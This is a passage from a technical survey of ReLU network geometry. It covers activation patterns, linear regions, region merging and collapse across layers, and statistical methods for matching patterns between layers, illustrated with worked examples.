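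| Layer 1 pattern | Inputs | Layer 2 patterns of those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | $x\le 0$ | 00 |
| 10 | $0<x\le 0.5$ | 10, 11 |
| 11 | $x>0.5$ | 11, 10, 00 |

Layer-1 pattern 10 leads to two different layer-2 patterns, and layer-2 pattern 10 comes from two different layer-1 patterns, so the match between the layers' patterns is many to many.

A layer pattern doesn't determine an affine map from the input either. Layer-2 pattern 10 covers the two intervals $(0,0.25)$ and $(0.75,1)$, where the output has slopes 4 and −4. The output is $2t$ on both intervals, but the slopes differ because $t$ rises with $x$ on the first and falls on the second.

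Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, proves the same point with a function that equals $x+1$ for $-1<x<0$ and $1-x$ for $0<x<1$. One network that computes it has two first-layer neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a second-layer neuron that subtracts both from 1. The second-layer neuron is on for all these inputs, so the second layer's pattern stays the same even though the function's slope changes at 0. Beshkov calls layer patterns "local" and prefix patterns "global".

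Researchers can still study the links between layer patterns on real data. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) represents these links as a graph. Each node is a layer pattern produced by at least one input in the dataset, and an edge connects two patterns in consecutive layers if the same input produces both. Each input follows one path through the graph, and the paths of different inputs can meet and separate again.

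Craighero and colleagues used the graph to group images of handwritten digits, working backwards from the last layer. Images with the same last-layer pattern stay together if they have the same label. If their labels differ, the method tries to separate them by their patterns one layer earlier, and so on. In three five-layer networks, the groups averaged only about three to five images, although the largest had up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were in groups of one. Images in a group tend to share a label, but this isn't independent evidence that the group is meaningful, because the method uses labels to decide where to split. The small average size also shows how quickly a dataset breaks up when the grouping takes several layers into account.

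### Why following a region is not evidence of a feature

If we follow the prefix pattern of the region around a photograph of a dog through 20 layers, we get an unbroken chain of regions, each inside the one before. The proof above doesn't depend on the weights, so such a chain also exists around the same photograph in a network with random weights, and around an image of pure noise. The chain is therefore no evidence about what the network has learned, including whether it refines a feature step by step. The same is true of a chain of suffix regions.

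Evidence for a feature has to come from a result that could have turned out differently. One such result would be that most of the dog photographs in a region stay together in one of its descendants, while a random network of the same size scatters them. Srivastava and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network gave this kind of evidence for a single layer.

### Why affine maps give no match between layers

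Affine maps describe what the network does in a region, not just which neurons are on, but they are hard to compare between layers of different widths. The matrix from the input to layer $\ell$ has one row for each neuron in layer $\ell$, and the matrix from layer $\ell$ to the output has one column for each, so neither type of matrix has the same size at both layers.

The map from input to output has a fixed size, but it depends on the whole network's activation pattern and is the same regardless of which layer is being studied. Comparing these maps can show that the network treats two inputs the same way, but not that a region at layer 3 corresponds to one at layer 7.

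Layers of equal width have another problem, because the scale of each neuron is arbitrary. Choose a positive number for each neuron in layer $\ell$ and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $C$. Multiply $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by $C$, and replace $W_{\ell+1}$ by $W_{\ell+1}C^{-1}$. ReLU satisfies $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for positive $c$, so the activations change from $x_\ell$ to $Cx_\ell$. As *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, the next layer then receives

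$$(W_{\ell+1}C^{-1})(Cx_\ell)=W_{\ell+1}x_\ell,$$

exactly as before. No pre-activation changes sign, so every activation pattern, every region and the network's function stay the same. But the map from the input to layer $\ell$ is now $C$ times what it was.

Rescaling neurons can make almost any comparison of these maps meaningless. On the region $(0.25, 0.5)$ of the worked network, the matrix to layer 1 is $(2,0)^\top$ and the matrix to layer 2 is $(4,8)^\top$. If we scale the first neuron of layer 1 by 2 and the second neuron of layer 2 by 0.001, and adjust their outgoing weights to compensate, the matrices become $(4,0)^\top$ and $(4,0.008)^\top$. They are now nearly identical, even though the network's function and regions haven't changed.

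Even at a single layer, the data may leave part of the map undetermined. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that first-layer weights can change along directions that never occur in the data without affecting the network's output on that data. For example, if the top-left pixel is zero in every image of a dataset, the weights on that pixel don't affect any of those images' outputs or activation patterns. They still affect a column of the affine map, and where each region ends for images in which that pixel is nonzero.

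### Why patterns cannot be compared bit by bit

The Hamming distance, a common way to compare two binary lists, counts the positions where they differ. It has no meaning for lists from different layers, because bits in the same position belong to unrelated neurons.

When two layers have the same width, one can calculate the distance between their activation patterns, but the result depends on the order of the neurons. At $x=0.1$, the worked network has pattern 10 at both layers, so the distance is 0. Swapping the two neurons of layer 2, together with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but it changes the layer-2 pattern to 01 and the distance to 2. Any method for matching layers should give the same answer before and after such a swap.

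That is a minimum requirement, since some networks allow further changes. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two has some range of weights for which reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function. It also constructs networks whose weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the same architecture could compute that function.

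Hamming distance makes sense for comparing two inputs on one fixed list of neurons, because reordering the neurons moves the bits of both patterns together. Gaines and Bi show that, for almost all weights, regions that share a face differ in exactly one bit. They also prove that the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the input dimension, whatever the network's width and depth. For 784-pixel images, that limit is 1,568.

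Even here, several boundaries can separate two regions whose patterns are a small distance apart. The intervals $(0,0.25)$ and $(0.75,1)$ have patterns 10, 10 and 11, 10, which differ in one bit. An input moving from one to the other crosses three boundaries, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The second neuron of layer 2 switches on at the first and off at the last, so its two changes cancel when the patterns are compared. Shifting the biases slightly wouldn't alter this. Gaines and Bi describe any two regions whose patterns differ in one bit as neighbours, which is true for one hidden layer but too broad for deeper networks.

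Finkel and colleagues show that, for networks without biases and with one hidden layer, the set of patterns that occur determines how the regions fit together. With more layers, two such networks can have exactly the same patterns while their regions fit together differently. The counterexample uses only three inputs and hidden layers of four neurons and one neuron.

### What does persist: a neuron's boundary

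Neither reordering nor rescaling changes the inputs at which a particular neuron switches. These inputs form a boundary that one can trace through the layers without making an arbitrary choice.

The boundary of a neuron in layer 5 is a hyperplane in the activation space of layer 4. In the activation space of layer 3, its boundary is the set of points that the network sends onto this hyperplane. Repeating this step back through the earlier layers gives the neuron's boundary in the input space. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) calls this set of inputs a "bent hyperplane". Grillo and Montúfar leave out any full-size region where the neuron's pre-activation is zero throughout.

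The bends follow a simple formula. Suppose an input crosses the boundary of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, which switches that neuron on. For neuron $i$ in the next layer, the row $G_{\ell+1,i}$, which gives its dependence on the input, changes by

$$G_{\ell+1,i}^{\text{on}}-G_{\ell+1,i}^{\text{off}}=W_{\ell+1,ij}\,G_{\ell,j}.$$

Here $W_{\ell+1,ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Since $G_{\ell+1,i}$ is perpendicular to neuron $i$'s boundary, the boundary turns unless the change is zero or parallel to $G_{\ell+1,i}$. For example, suppose the first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, and a second-layer neuron adds them and subtracts 1. For negative $x$, its boundary is the horizontal line $y=1$. At $(0,1)$ it meets the first neuron's boundary, $x=0$, and turns onto the diagonal $x+y=1$. At $(1,0)$ it turns again and runs down along $x=1$. At the first bend,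 the perpendicular changes from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the difference $(1,0)$ is perpendicular to the first neuron's boundary.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* proves that, for almost all networks where activation regions and linear regions coincide, a neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and nowhere else. So when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, both belong to the same layer. Rolnick and Kording used this to recover weights from a network's outputs alone, reconstructing the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

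Parts of a boundary can be invisible in the output. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. In Grillo and Montúfar's analysis, crossing neuron $i$'s boundary in layer $\ell$ changes the matrix from input to output by

$$\big(W_{L+1}D_L W_L\cdots D_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}\,e_i\big)\,G_{\ell,i}.$$

The part in brackets is the neuron's effect on the output, and $G_{\ell,i}$ is the input's effect on the neuron. For almost all weights, the product is zero only where every neuron in some layer is off. Grillo and Montúfar also prove that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, two networks that compute the same function have the same visible boundaries, even if their weights differ.

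This is persistence of neurons, not of regions. A region has many boundaries, and tracing each of them back to the input doesn't identify a counterpart for the region at a later layer. A single boundary can also have several separate pieces, such as the points 0.25 and 0.75 for the second neuron of layer 2. Treating the inputs on one side of a boundary as a feature also means treating single neurons as the units of meaning again, although many of them are polysemantic.

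The table compares the criteria, with a neuron's boundary in the last row.

| Criterion | What it preserves | When it holds trivially | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | The exact set of inputs | Every data point is alone in its region | A neuron in the next layer switches inside the region |
| Same layer pattern | The on/off states of one layer | Both layers have the same width and are entirely on or entirely off | Widths differ or someone reorders the neurons; links between patterns are many to many |
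| Same prefix pattern | The affine map from the input to the layer | Always, if having one ancestor is enough | As a one-to-one match, when the next layer cuts the region |
| Same suffix pattern | The affine map from the layer to the output | Always, if entering one region of the next layer is enough | As a one-to-one match, when two regions differ only in the next layer's pattern |
| Same affine map | The local linear behaviour | Always for the map from input to output, which is the same at every layer | For maps to or from a hidden layer, when widths differ or someone rescales or reorders neurons |
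| Same neuron boundary | The inputs at which one neuron switches | Always, when traced back from the neuron's layer to the input | As a match between regions or between neurons in different layers; parts of it may not affect the output |

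## Checking where regions split, merge or collapse

Beshkov proves that a ReLU network can map two different inputs to the same point in only two ways. Rank collapse occurs when the affine map on a region loses dimensions, so that different inputs within that region land on the same point. Overlap occurs when the images of two regions share points. Later layers cannot undo either change unless a skip connection carries earlier activations forward. Further layers can also split prefix regions but never enlarge them, even though the sets of inputs mapped to the same point can only grow with depth.

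### How distinct inputs become identical

Write $\Phi_\ell(x)$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ at input $x$. Beshkov calls two inputs equivalent if they have the same activations:

$$x\sim_\ell x' \quad\text{if}\quad \Phi_\ell(x)=\Phi_\ell(x')$$

The equivalence class $[x]$ contains every input equivalent to $x$. If the network has merged nothing, each class has one member. Suppose a class has two members, $x$ and $x'$. If they lie in the same region, one affine map with matrix $A_\ell$ sends both to the same point, so $A_\ell(x-x')=0$ and the map has lost the direction from one to the other. If they lie in different regions, the images of those regions share a point. The overlap decomposition collects the classes of this second type:

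$$\mathcal{O}_\ell=\big\{[x] : \Phi_\ell(x)\in\Phi_\ell(P_i)\cap\Phi_\ell(P_j)\ \text{for some } P_i\ne P_j\big\}$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are prefix regions up to layer $\ell$.

The worked network contains both collapse and overlap. For every negative $x$, all first-layer activations are zero, so layer 1 maps the entire half-line to the single point $(0,0)$. Inputs above 1 are still distinct after layer 1, but the difference $t$ between their two first-layer activations is negative, so layer 2 maps them all to $(0,0)$, the same point as the negative inputs.

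The inputs $0.2$ and $0.8$ map to the same point even though no region collapses. At layer 1 they are $(0.4, 0)$ and $(1.6, 1.2)$. Layer 2 depends only on $t$, which is $0.4$ for both, so both become $(0.8, 0)$. From then on, nothing that uses only the activations can tell them apart, including a clustering algorithm, a trained classifier and the rest of the network. Their prefix patterns (10, 10 for $0.2$ and 11, 10 for $0.8$) still differ, but only because they include the layer 1 pattern.

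Layer 2 maps all of both $(0,0.25)$ and $(0.75,1)$ onto the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, in opposite directions. It also maps the two middle intervals onto one segment, from $(1,0)$ to $(2,2)$. The network's six prefix regions have only three different images at layer 2.

### Tests for each event

| Event | Test | Worked network |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Find the largest and smallest pre-activation of each next-layer neuron over the region. A neuron splits the region if one is positive and the other negative | On $(0,0.5]$, $8x-2$ runs from $-2$ to $2$, so the region splits at $0.25$ |
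| Rank collapse | Compute the rank of $A_\ell$ and compare it with the number of input dimensions | For $x<0$, $A_1=(0,0)^\top$ has rank 0 |
| Overlap | Look for a point in another region with the same activations | $0.2$ has the twin $0.8$ |

The rank test can be misleading when the data don't fill the input space. Images with 784 pixels might vary in only ten or so independent ways, and a map of rank 50 could preserve all of them. The test should check whether the map loses a direction in which the data vary.

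For the overlap test, take a point $p$ in region $P_1$ and ask whether region $P_2$ contains a twin. Let $H_2x\le h_2$ be the inequalities that define $P_2$, and let $A^{(j)}x+c^{(j)}$ be the affine map from region $P_j$ to the layer under study. Beshkov's linear program is then

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that}\quad H_2\,x\le h_2,\qquad A^{(2)}x+c^{(2)}=A^{(1)}p+c^{(1)}$$

Any solution is a twin, so there is nothing to maximise. For $p=0.2$ and $P_2=(0.75,1)$, the map on $P_2$ is $(4-4x,\,0)$. Setting this equal to $(0.8,0)$ gives $x=0.8$, which lies inside $P_2$. On the region $(0.25,0.5)$, the map is $(4x,\,8x-2)$, and no $x$ satisfies both $4x=0.8$ and $8x-2=0$.

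That last calculation is unnecessary when the two regions have different layer patterns. The activations of a hidden layer determine which of its neurons are on, so regions with different patterns can't overlap there. For the same reason, a single ReLU layer never produces an overlap, as Beshkov also proves. One can also treat $p$ as a second unknown, constrained to $P_1$, so that a single program can check whether the two images meet anywhere.

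Beshkov's algorithm then links overlapping points into groups, which are coarser than the equivalence classes because they can include points that don't coincide. In the worked network, $0.1$, $0.2$, $0.8$ and $0.9$ would form one group at layer 2, although $0.1$ coincides only with $0.9$, and $0.2$ only with $0.8$. The coarser grouping is harmless when counting the holes in a dataset, which is what Beshkov designed the method for.

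### Folding

In Montúfar and colleagues' account of folding, a map $F$ identifies two sets $S$ and $T$ if $F(S)=F(T)$. For example, the map that sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ folds the plane twice, mapping all four quadrants onto the first. Whatever later layers compute on that quadrant then appears in all four quadrants of the input space, although the network computes it only once.

Their construction folds a line with $p$ neurons, combined with alternating signs:

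$$\tilde h(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)+2\max(0,x-2)-\dots$$

This function rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and so on, so it maps $p$ neighbouring unit intervals onto the same one. (The formula comes from their proof. The biases in their main text are half as large and would put the folds in the wrong places.) With $d$ inputs and $p$ neurons for each, one layer identifies $p^d$ cubes, and the next layer can fold the result again. For $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, where $n$ is a multiple of $d$, this gives at least

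$$\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{d(L-1)}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

linear regions. Three layers of four neurons on two inputs can thus produce 176 regions, while a single layer of 12 neurons can produce at most 79.

The alternating sum forms only when the next layer applies its weights, and it is not the activation of any neuron. This is why folding can occur even though there are no overlaps in a single layer. In the worked network, $t$ is this sum.

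There is little evidence that trained networks fold their inputs so neatly. Montúfar and colleagues looked for folding in a trained network by taking two examples that produced similar activations in a hidden neuron and adjusting one until the activations matched exactly. But a neuron reduces many inputs to one number, so such pairs are easy to find, and a match on one neuron doesn't mean that the whole layer gives both examples the same output. Random weights rarely produce repeated folding either. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine restrict the weights so that a network of depth $d$ starts with exactly $2^d$ regions and keeps them throughout training.

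### Does merging end a region or build a feature?

The regions $(0,0.25)$ and $(0.75,1)$ have the same image at layer 2. Someone tracking $(0,0.25)$ could conclude that it ends there, or that layer 2 has built one representation from two regions. Between 0 and 1, $t$ is twice the distance to the nearer endpoint. Layer 2 preserves this distance but not which endpoint is nearer.

Both descriptions of the calculation are correct. The merger shows that $(0,0.25)$ does not persist as a separate unit. A group of regions could still carry one feature, provided the group includes both intervals from the start. But the intervals' images are far apart at layer 1, so there must be a reason to group them there. If the only reason is that they merge later, the group persists by construction.

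A small example from Beshkov shows that a network's treatment of the data doesn't determine the history of its regions. The task, known as XOR, is to give one answer for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and another for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One network solves it with a single layer:

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+y-0.5),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y-0.5)\big)$$

Both neurons are off at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which therefore lie in the same region and collapse to the same point. A second network has a layer of four neurons followed by a layer of two. It places $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in different regions at layer 1 and sends both to the origin at layer 2. The two networks group the four inputs in the same way, but only the second does it by merging regions. (Beshkov presents the second network as a case of overlap without collapse, which is true only of the four data points. Nearby inputs such as $(0.1,0)$ also go to the origin,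 so there is collapse around $(0,0)$ too.)

### When merging need not occur

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same point. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) gives a condition for a single ReLU layer whose inputs come from an open or strictly convex set, such as a ball. The layer is injective exactly when, at every input in the set, the weight vectors of the neurons whose pre-activation is zero or positive span the whole input space.

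Half of the proof concerns rank collapse. If the weight vectors of the on-neurons don't span the input space, some direction is perpendicular to all of them. A small step in that direction changes none of their activations and leaves the off-neurons off, so two different inputs produce the same activations. The other half excludes inputs that lie exactly on a neuron's boundary. Two inputs with the same activations have the same neurons on, with the same values. If those neurons' weight vectors span the space, the values determine the input, so the two inputs must be equal.

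*Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) credits Puthawala and colleagues with the version of this condition that covers the whole input space. It implies that the layer needs at least twice as many neurons as inputs. Far out in any direction, the biases become negligible, so a typical neuron that is on in that direction is off in the opposite one. In each direction, the weight vectors of the neurons that are on must span the input space, and the two sets of neurons don't overlap.

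The requirement for injectivity can be much weaker on a bounded set. With suitable biases, every neuron is on for every point in a ball, and the layer then needs only as many neurons as input dimensions. Haider and colleagues give two numerical methods for estimating how far the biases can shift before injectivity fails on a given set. Later layers may also need fewer neurons, because their inputs are never negative. For example, a layer with an identity weight matrix and zero biases passes such inputs on unchanged.

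The factor of two also appears in random networks. *Transforming Rank* (2026) points out that the rank of a layer's map cannot exceed the number of neurons that are on. About half the neurons are on at initialisation, so a layer typically needs twice as many neurons as input dimensions to keep full rank.

Counting dimensions gives a similar rule for overlaps. Suppose the data vary in $d$ independent ways, two regions have distinct images at one layer, and the same $k$ neurons are on for both at the next. The differences between points in the two images then fill at most $2d$ dimensions. For two points to coincide at the next layer, their difference must satisfy $k$ linear equations. With generic weights, this leaves an overlap of at most $2d-k$ dimensions, and no overlap if $k>2d$. Wide layers should therefore rarely merge regions exactly, unless training has given them special weights. (The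 worked network has such weights: both second-layer neurons depend only on $t$, so its middle intervals overlap completely even though $k=2d$.)

With a skip connection, even a single layer can make the images of two regions overlap. For example, a layer that adds its input to its ReLU output can compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)=|x|$, which sends $1$ and $-1$ to the same point.

### Overlaps in trained networks

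Beshkov measured overlaps in networks that classified points on four concentric spheres, with radii of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and alternating labels. The task had three versions, which used circles, ordinary spheres and three-dimensional spheres in four-dimensional space, with 500 points on each sphere. For each version, Beshkov trained ten networks with four hidden layers of 25 neurons and two outputs, and computed the regions and overlaps before and after training.

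In the network that Beshkov plotted, data points overlapped only in the last layer. This is consistent with the hidden layers being wide relative to the dimension of the data. For the ordinary and three-dimensional spheres, some points had to merge in the two-dimensional output, because every continuous map from such a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place.

After training, the overlapping regions had less volume. There were also more of them, but the increase was statistically significant only for the ordinary and three-dimensional spheres. Regions that didn't overlap also shrank. More overlaps therefore don't mean that training merged more of the input space.

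In another experiment, Beshkov reran a 2020 analysis by Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim. The original analysis used distances between activations and found that the early layers of trained networks quickly reduce the number of holes and disconnected pieces in a dataset. Beshkov used three datasets (disks, linked rings and nested spherical shells), with 30 networks per dataset, each nine layers deep and 15 neurons wide. The distance-based method again showed a rapid decline. When Beshkov counted points as merged only if their activations were identical, the decline was much more gradual. Two groups of activations that a clustering algorithm puts together may therefore still be distinct inputs to the next layer.

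The method assumes that the data inside each region form a convex set. If they do, collapse within a region neither creates nor destroys holes, so overlaps alone determine the holes in the layer's representation. Collapse still destroys distinctions between inputs, so anyone tracking a region also has to check its rank. Beshkov argues that large networks satisfy the convexity assumption because their regions are small. But an arc of a circle isn't convex, however short it is, so the circles in the experiment violate the assumption. The proof also works under the weaker condition that the inputs in a region which collapse to one point form a set that can shrink to a point without tearing. Short arcs are more likely to satisfy this condition.

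Sampling causes two kinds of error. The test misses any twin that lies in a region without data. If the dataset for the worked network contained only $0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.3$, for example, the test would miss the overlap with $(0.75,1)$. The linear program may also find a twin that resembles no real data, such as an image of noise that lies in the same region as a photograph.

Testing every pair of regions for overlap takes too much computation in high dimensions, because wide networks put nearly every data point in its own region. In Beshkov's widest network for MNIST, each occupied region in the third and fourth layers held only one of the 60,000 images. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that 2,000 test points fell into an average of 1,988 regions in networks with 1,024 hidden neurons. At one point per region, 8,000 points give about 32 million pairs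 to test. Beshkov's algorithm skips pairs whose activations are far apart, which saves time but can miss overlaps.

### How rank and region density change during training

Training a classifier can greatly increase collapse. Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, trained a network with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 neurons on MNIST, to a test accuracy above 98.4 per cent. Before training, the average rank at the test images was about half the layer's width, or about 50 in the 100-neuron layer. Training reduced the rank in that layer towards 7. Published estimates of the number of independent ways in which MNIST images vary range from 7 to 13, so the trained network may have discarded real differences between images, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Training also reduced the rank for random noise,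 though much less.

The effect depends on the task. Beshkov and Einevoll also trained networks to compute the sum of the squares of 20 inputs, either exactly or rounded to a few levels, and counted the active neurons, whose number limits the rank. The count fell during training when the sum was rounded to two or three levels, which resembles classification, but rose when the sum was exact. Low-rank regions were also rare in the networks from Beshkov's later experiment on disks, rings and shells, although these were classifiers. Those networks had 15 neurons per layer for data in two or three dimensions, while the MNIST network compressed 784 pixels into 100 neurons.

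Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, connect rank with the density of region boundaries. They define local complexity, $\mathrm{LC}$, as the average density of boundaries around the data when the biases receive a little random noise. The local rank of layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{LR}_\ell$, is the average rank of the map from the input to that layer's pre-activations. One of their bounds is

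$$\mathrm{LC}\;\le\; d\,C_{\text{bias}}\,C_{\text{grad}}\sum_\ell\sqrt{\mathrm{LR}_\ell}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $C_{\text{bias}}$ depends only on the noise, and $C_{\text{grad}}$ limits how steeply any neuron's pre-activation can change with the input. If these constants stay fixed, low rank in every layer forces boundaries near the data to be sparse.

In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained to map one set of normally distributed data to another, local complexity and rank both fell late in training, the rank quite suddenly. Patel and Montúfar also saw local complexity fall late in training on 1,000 MNIST images. They report that the rank can behave in more complicated ways on other datasets. Because the bound is only an upper limit, boundaries can become sparser without the rank falling.

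The number of regions also depends on the training method. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, by counting regions on a plane through three images from different classes. After 100 epochs on MNIST, the classifier had 12,817 regions on the plane and an accuracy of 88.0 per cent. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images, had 4,297 regions and 83.5 per cent. SimSiam, which trains only for similar outputs between copies, had 3,653 regions and 79.2 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the classifier had 78,178 regions, nearly ten times SimCLR's 8,080.

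A low count doesn't by itself show whether few or many inputs share a region. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that data can occupy very few activation patterns after training, unlike in the networks that gave almost every test point its own region. Muthivhi and van Zyl describe falling counts as neighbouring regions merging, but they mean merging during training, not from one layer to the next. A count on a fixed plane can also fall because a boundary has moved off the plane. Because the count covers all the layers at once, it can't show whether two regions that are separate at layer 3 have merged at layer 4.

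## Matching activation patterns across layers over a dataset

The weights alone don't determine which activation pattern at one layer corresponds to a pattern at another, but a dataset can be used to find possible matches. If nearly the same inputs share one pattern at layer 3 and another at layer 4, the two patterns may be a match. Finding such pairs only requires counting how often patterns at the two layers occur together. It is harder to rule out matches that arise because the sample is small, the inputs share a class label, or each layer computes its output from the previous layer's.

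### Tables of patterns and two scores

We run every input in the dataset through the network and record its activation pattern at each layer. For any two layers, we make a table with a row for each pattern that occurs at the earlier layer and a column for each pattern that occurs at the later one. Each cell holds the number of inputs with both patterns.

Jaccard overlap compares one row with one column. Let $S_a$ be the set of inputs with pattern $a$ at the earlier layer and $T_b$ the set with pattern $b$ at the later layer. Then

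$$J(a,b)=\frac{|S_a\cap T_b|}{|S_a\cup T_b|}$$

This is 1 if the two patterns contain exactly the same inputs and 0 if they have none in common.

Mutual information scores the whole table. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of inputs with both patterns, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ the shares with each. Then

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing an input's pattern at one layer reduces uncertainty about its pattern at the other. It is zero if the two patterns are independent.

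Here is the table for the worked network (one input, two layers of two neurons), with inputs spread uniformly over $(0,1)$:

| | Layer 2 pattern 10 | Layer 2 pattern 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 pattern 10 | 25%, from $(0, 0.25)$ | 25%, from $(0.25, 0.5)$ |
| Layer 1 pattern 11 | 25%, from $(0.75, 1)$ | 25%, from $(0.5, 0.75)$ |

Any row and column share a quarter of the inputs and together cover three quarters, so every pair has a Jaccard overlap of 1/3. Every cell also equals the product of its row and column shares, $0.5\times0.5$, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits. Knowing an input's layer-1 pattern therefore doesn't help in guessing its layer-2 pattern. The layer-1 activations still determine the layer-2 pattern, but through their sizes, which the layer-1 pattern leaves out.

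Two unrelated halves of a dataset have a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 on average, so an overlap of 1/3 between halves is not a sign of partial persistence. Larger sets overlap more by chance. Two unrelated patterns that each cover 90 per cent of the inputs share 81 per cent and together cover 99 per cent, which gives an overlap of 0.82.

Both scores also depend on the dataset. If the inputs to the worked network are uniform on $(-1,1)$ instead, half of them have pattern 00 at both layers. That pair has an overlap of 1, and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. But the match is perfect only because the whole first layer is off for negative inputs.

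Jaccard overlap can hide a clean split. If a region divides into two equal halves, each half has an overlap of only 1/2 with its parent, even if no other inputs join it. Two shares help identify splits and merges: $|S_a\cap T_b|/|S_a|$, the share of $a$'s inputs that go on to $b$, and $|S_a\cap T_b|/|T_b|$, the share of $b$'s inputs that came from $a$. After a clean split, the share that came from $a$ is 1 for each half. If two regions merge completely, the share that goes on to $b$ is 1 for each of them.

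### When every input has its own pattern

If 1,000 inputs each have a unique pattern at both layers, every row and column of the table contains a single input. Every match then has a Jaccard overlap of 1, and the mutual information is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, the highest value that 1,000 inputs allow. Any network that gives each input its own pattern at both layers would produce these scores, even if the layer-2 patterns were randomly shuffled among the inputs, so we can conclude from them only that the network has many patterns.

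Real networks come close to this. Sattelberg and colleagues tested simple networks, including one with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and found that fewer than 1 per cent of MNIST images shared a region with another image.

Patterns that repeat can still give misleading scores. Suppose each layer has 100 equally common patterns, the two layers' patterns are unrelated, and the dataset has 1,000 inputs. The table of pattern pairs has 10,000 cells, so most of the occupied cells contain just one input. The mutual information calculated from this table averages about 3.3 bits, half the maximum of 6.6, although the true value is zero. With ten patterns per layer, the average falls to about 0.06 bits.

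### Held-out inputs, groups and baselines

One remedy is to find the matches on half of the inputs and score them on the other half. If every input has its own pattern, the held-out inputs have patterns that never occurred in the first half, so the matches predict nothing about them. Scoring on held-out inputs also corrects for the luck in picking each pattern's best partner from many candidates.

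To get patterns that recur, one can group similar patterns within each layer by Hamming distance, then assign each held-out input to the nearest group at each layer. Each layer needs to be grouped independently, because if the groups at layer 4 depend on those at layer 3, or on the labels, some of the agreement is built in. The Jaccard overlap is 1 both with a single group per layer, where the mutual information is zero, and with one group per input, where it is at its maximum. A match is more convincing if it holds for a range of group numbers between these extremes.

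A shuffled baseline shows how high the scores would be by chance. The layer-4 groups are randomly reassigned among the inputs many times, with the layer-3 groups held fixed, and the scores are recalculated each time. This preserves the group sizes but removes any relationship between the layers. In the example with 1,000 unique patterns, the shuffled scores equal the real ones. In the example with 100 unrelated patterns per layer, shuffling gives about 3.3 bits, the same as the original table.

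In a trained classifier, two layers may also match because both sort the inputs by class. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and both layers have one group for each animal. The mutual information is 1 bit, well above the shuffled baseline. But it stays at 1 bit if we shuffle the layer-4 group labels separately within each class, so the match contains no information beyond the class. If both layers also put tabby cats in their own group, shuffling within each class would lower the mutual information.

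Beating a shuffled baseline is still easy, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. Inputs that are close together tend to share patterns at both layers, whatever the weights. An untrained network with the same architecture is a harder baseline to beat. Srivastava and colleagues saw some structure in an untrained network's first hidden layer but none in its last, so part of the structure in early layers may come from the data and the architecture. To attribute a match to training, one should apply the same grouping to several untrained networks and check that their scores are clearly lower.

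### The activation-pattern graph

Craighero and colleagues built a graph that links layer patterns produced by the same input. For every pair of consecutive layers, the graph contains nearly the same information as these tables, but its links don't record how many inputs produced them. Adding these counts to the links would give the tables.

Monke and colleagues use exact decision trees, which need no matching score because they follow prefix patterns. However, they acknowledge that the trees may not scale to image tasks.

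The algorithm for grouping inputs with the graph works backwards from the output:

1. Add a final node, connect it to every last-layer pattern, and put the whole dataset there as one group.
2. Take a group and divide it according to its inputs' patterns one layer earlier. For the initial group, that is the last hidden layer.
3. Calculate how much the division reduces the mixture of predicted labels.
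4. If there is any reduction, keep the parts and treat each of them in the same way. Otherwise, leave the group whole.
5. Stop dividing a group when it contains one input or has reached the first layer.

Step 3 uses information gain. If a group $C$ divides into parts $C_i$, the gain is

$$H(C)-\sum_i\frac{|C_i|}{|C|}\,H(C_i)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted labels, which is zero if all the labels in a group are the same. (In the published pseudocode, a "break" at step 5 would end the whole procedure as soon as one group is finished. The algorithm should instead move on to the next group.)

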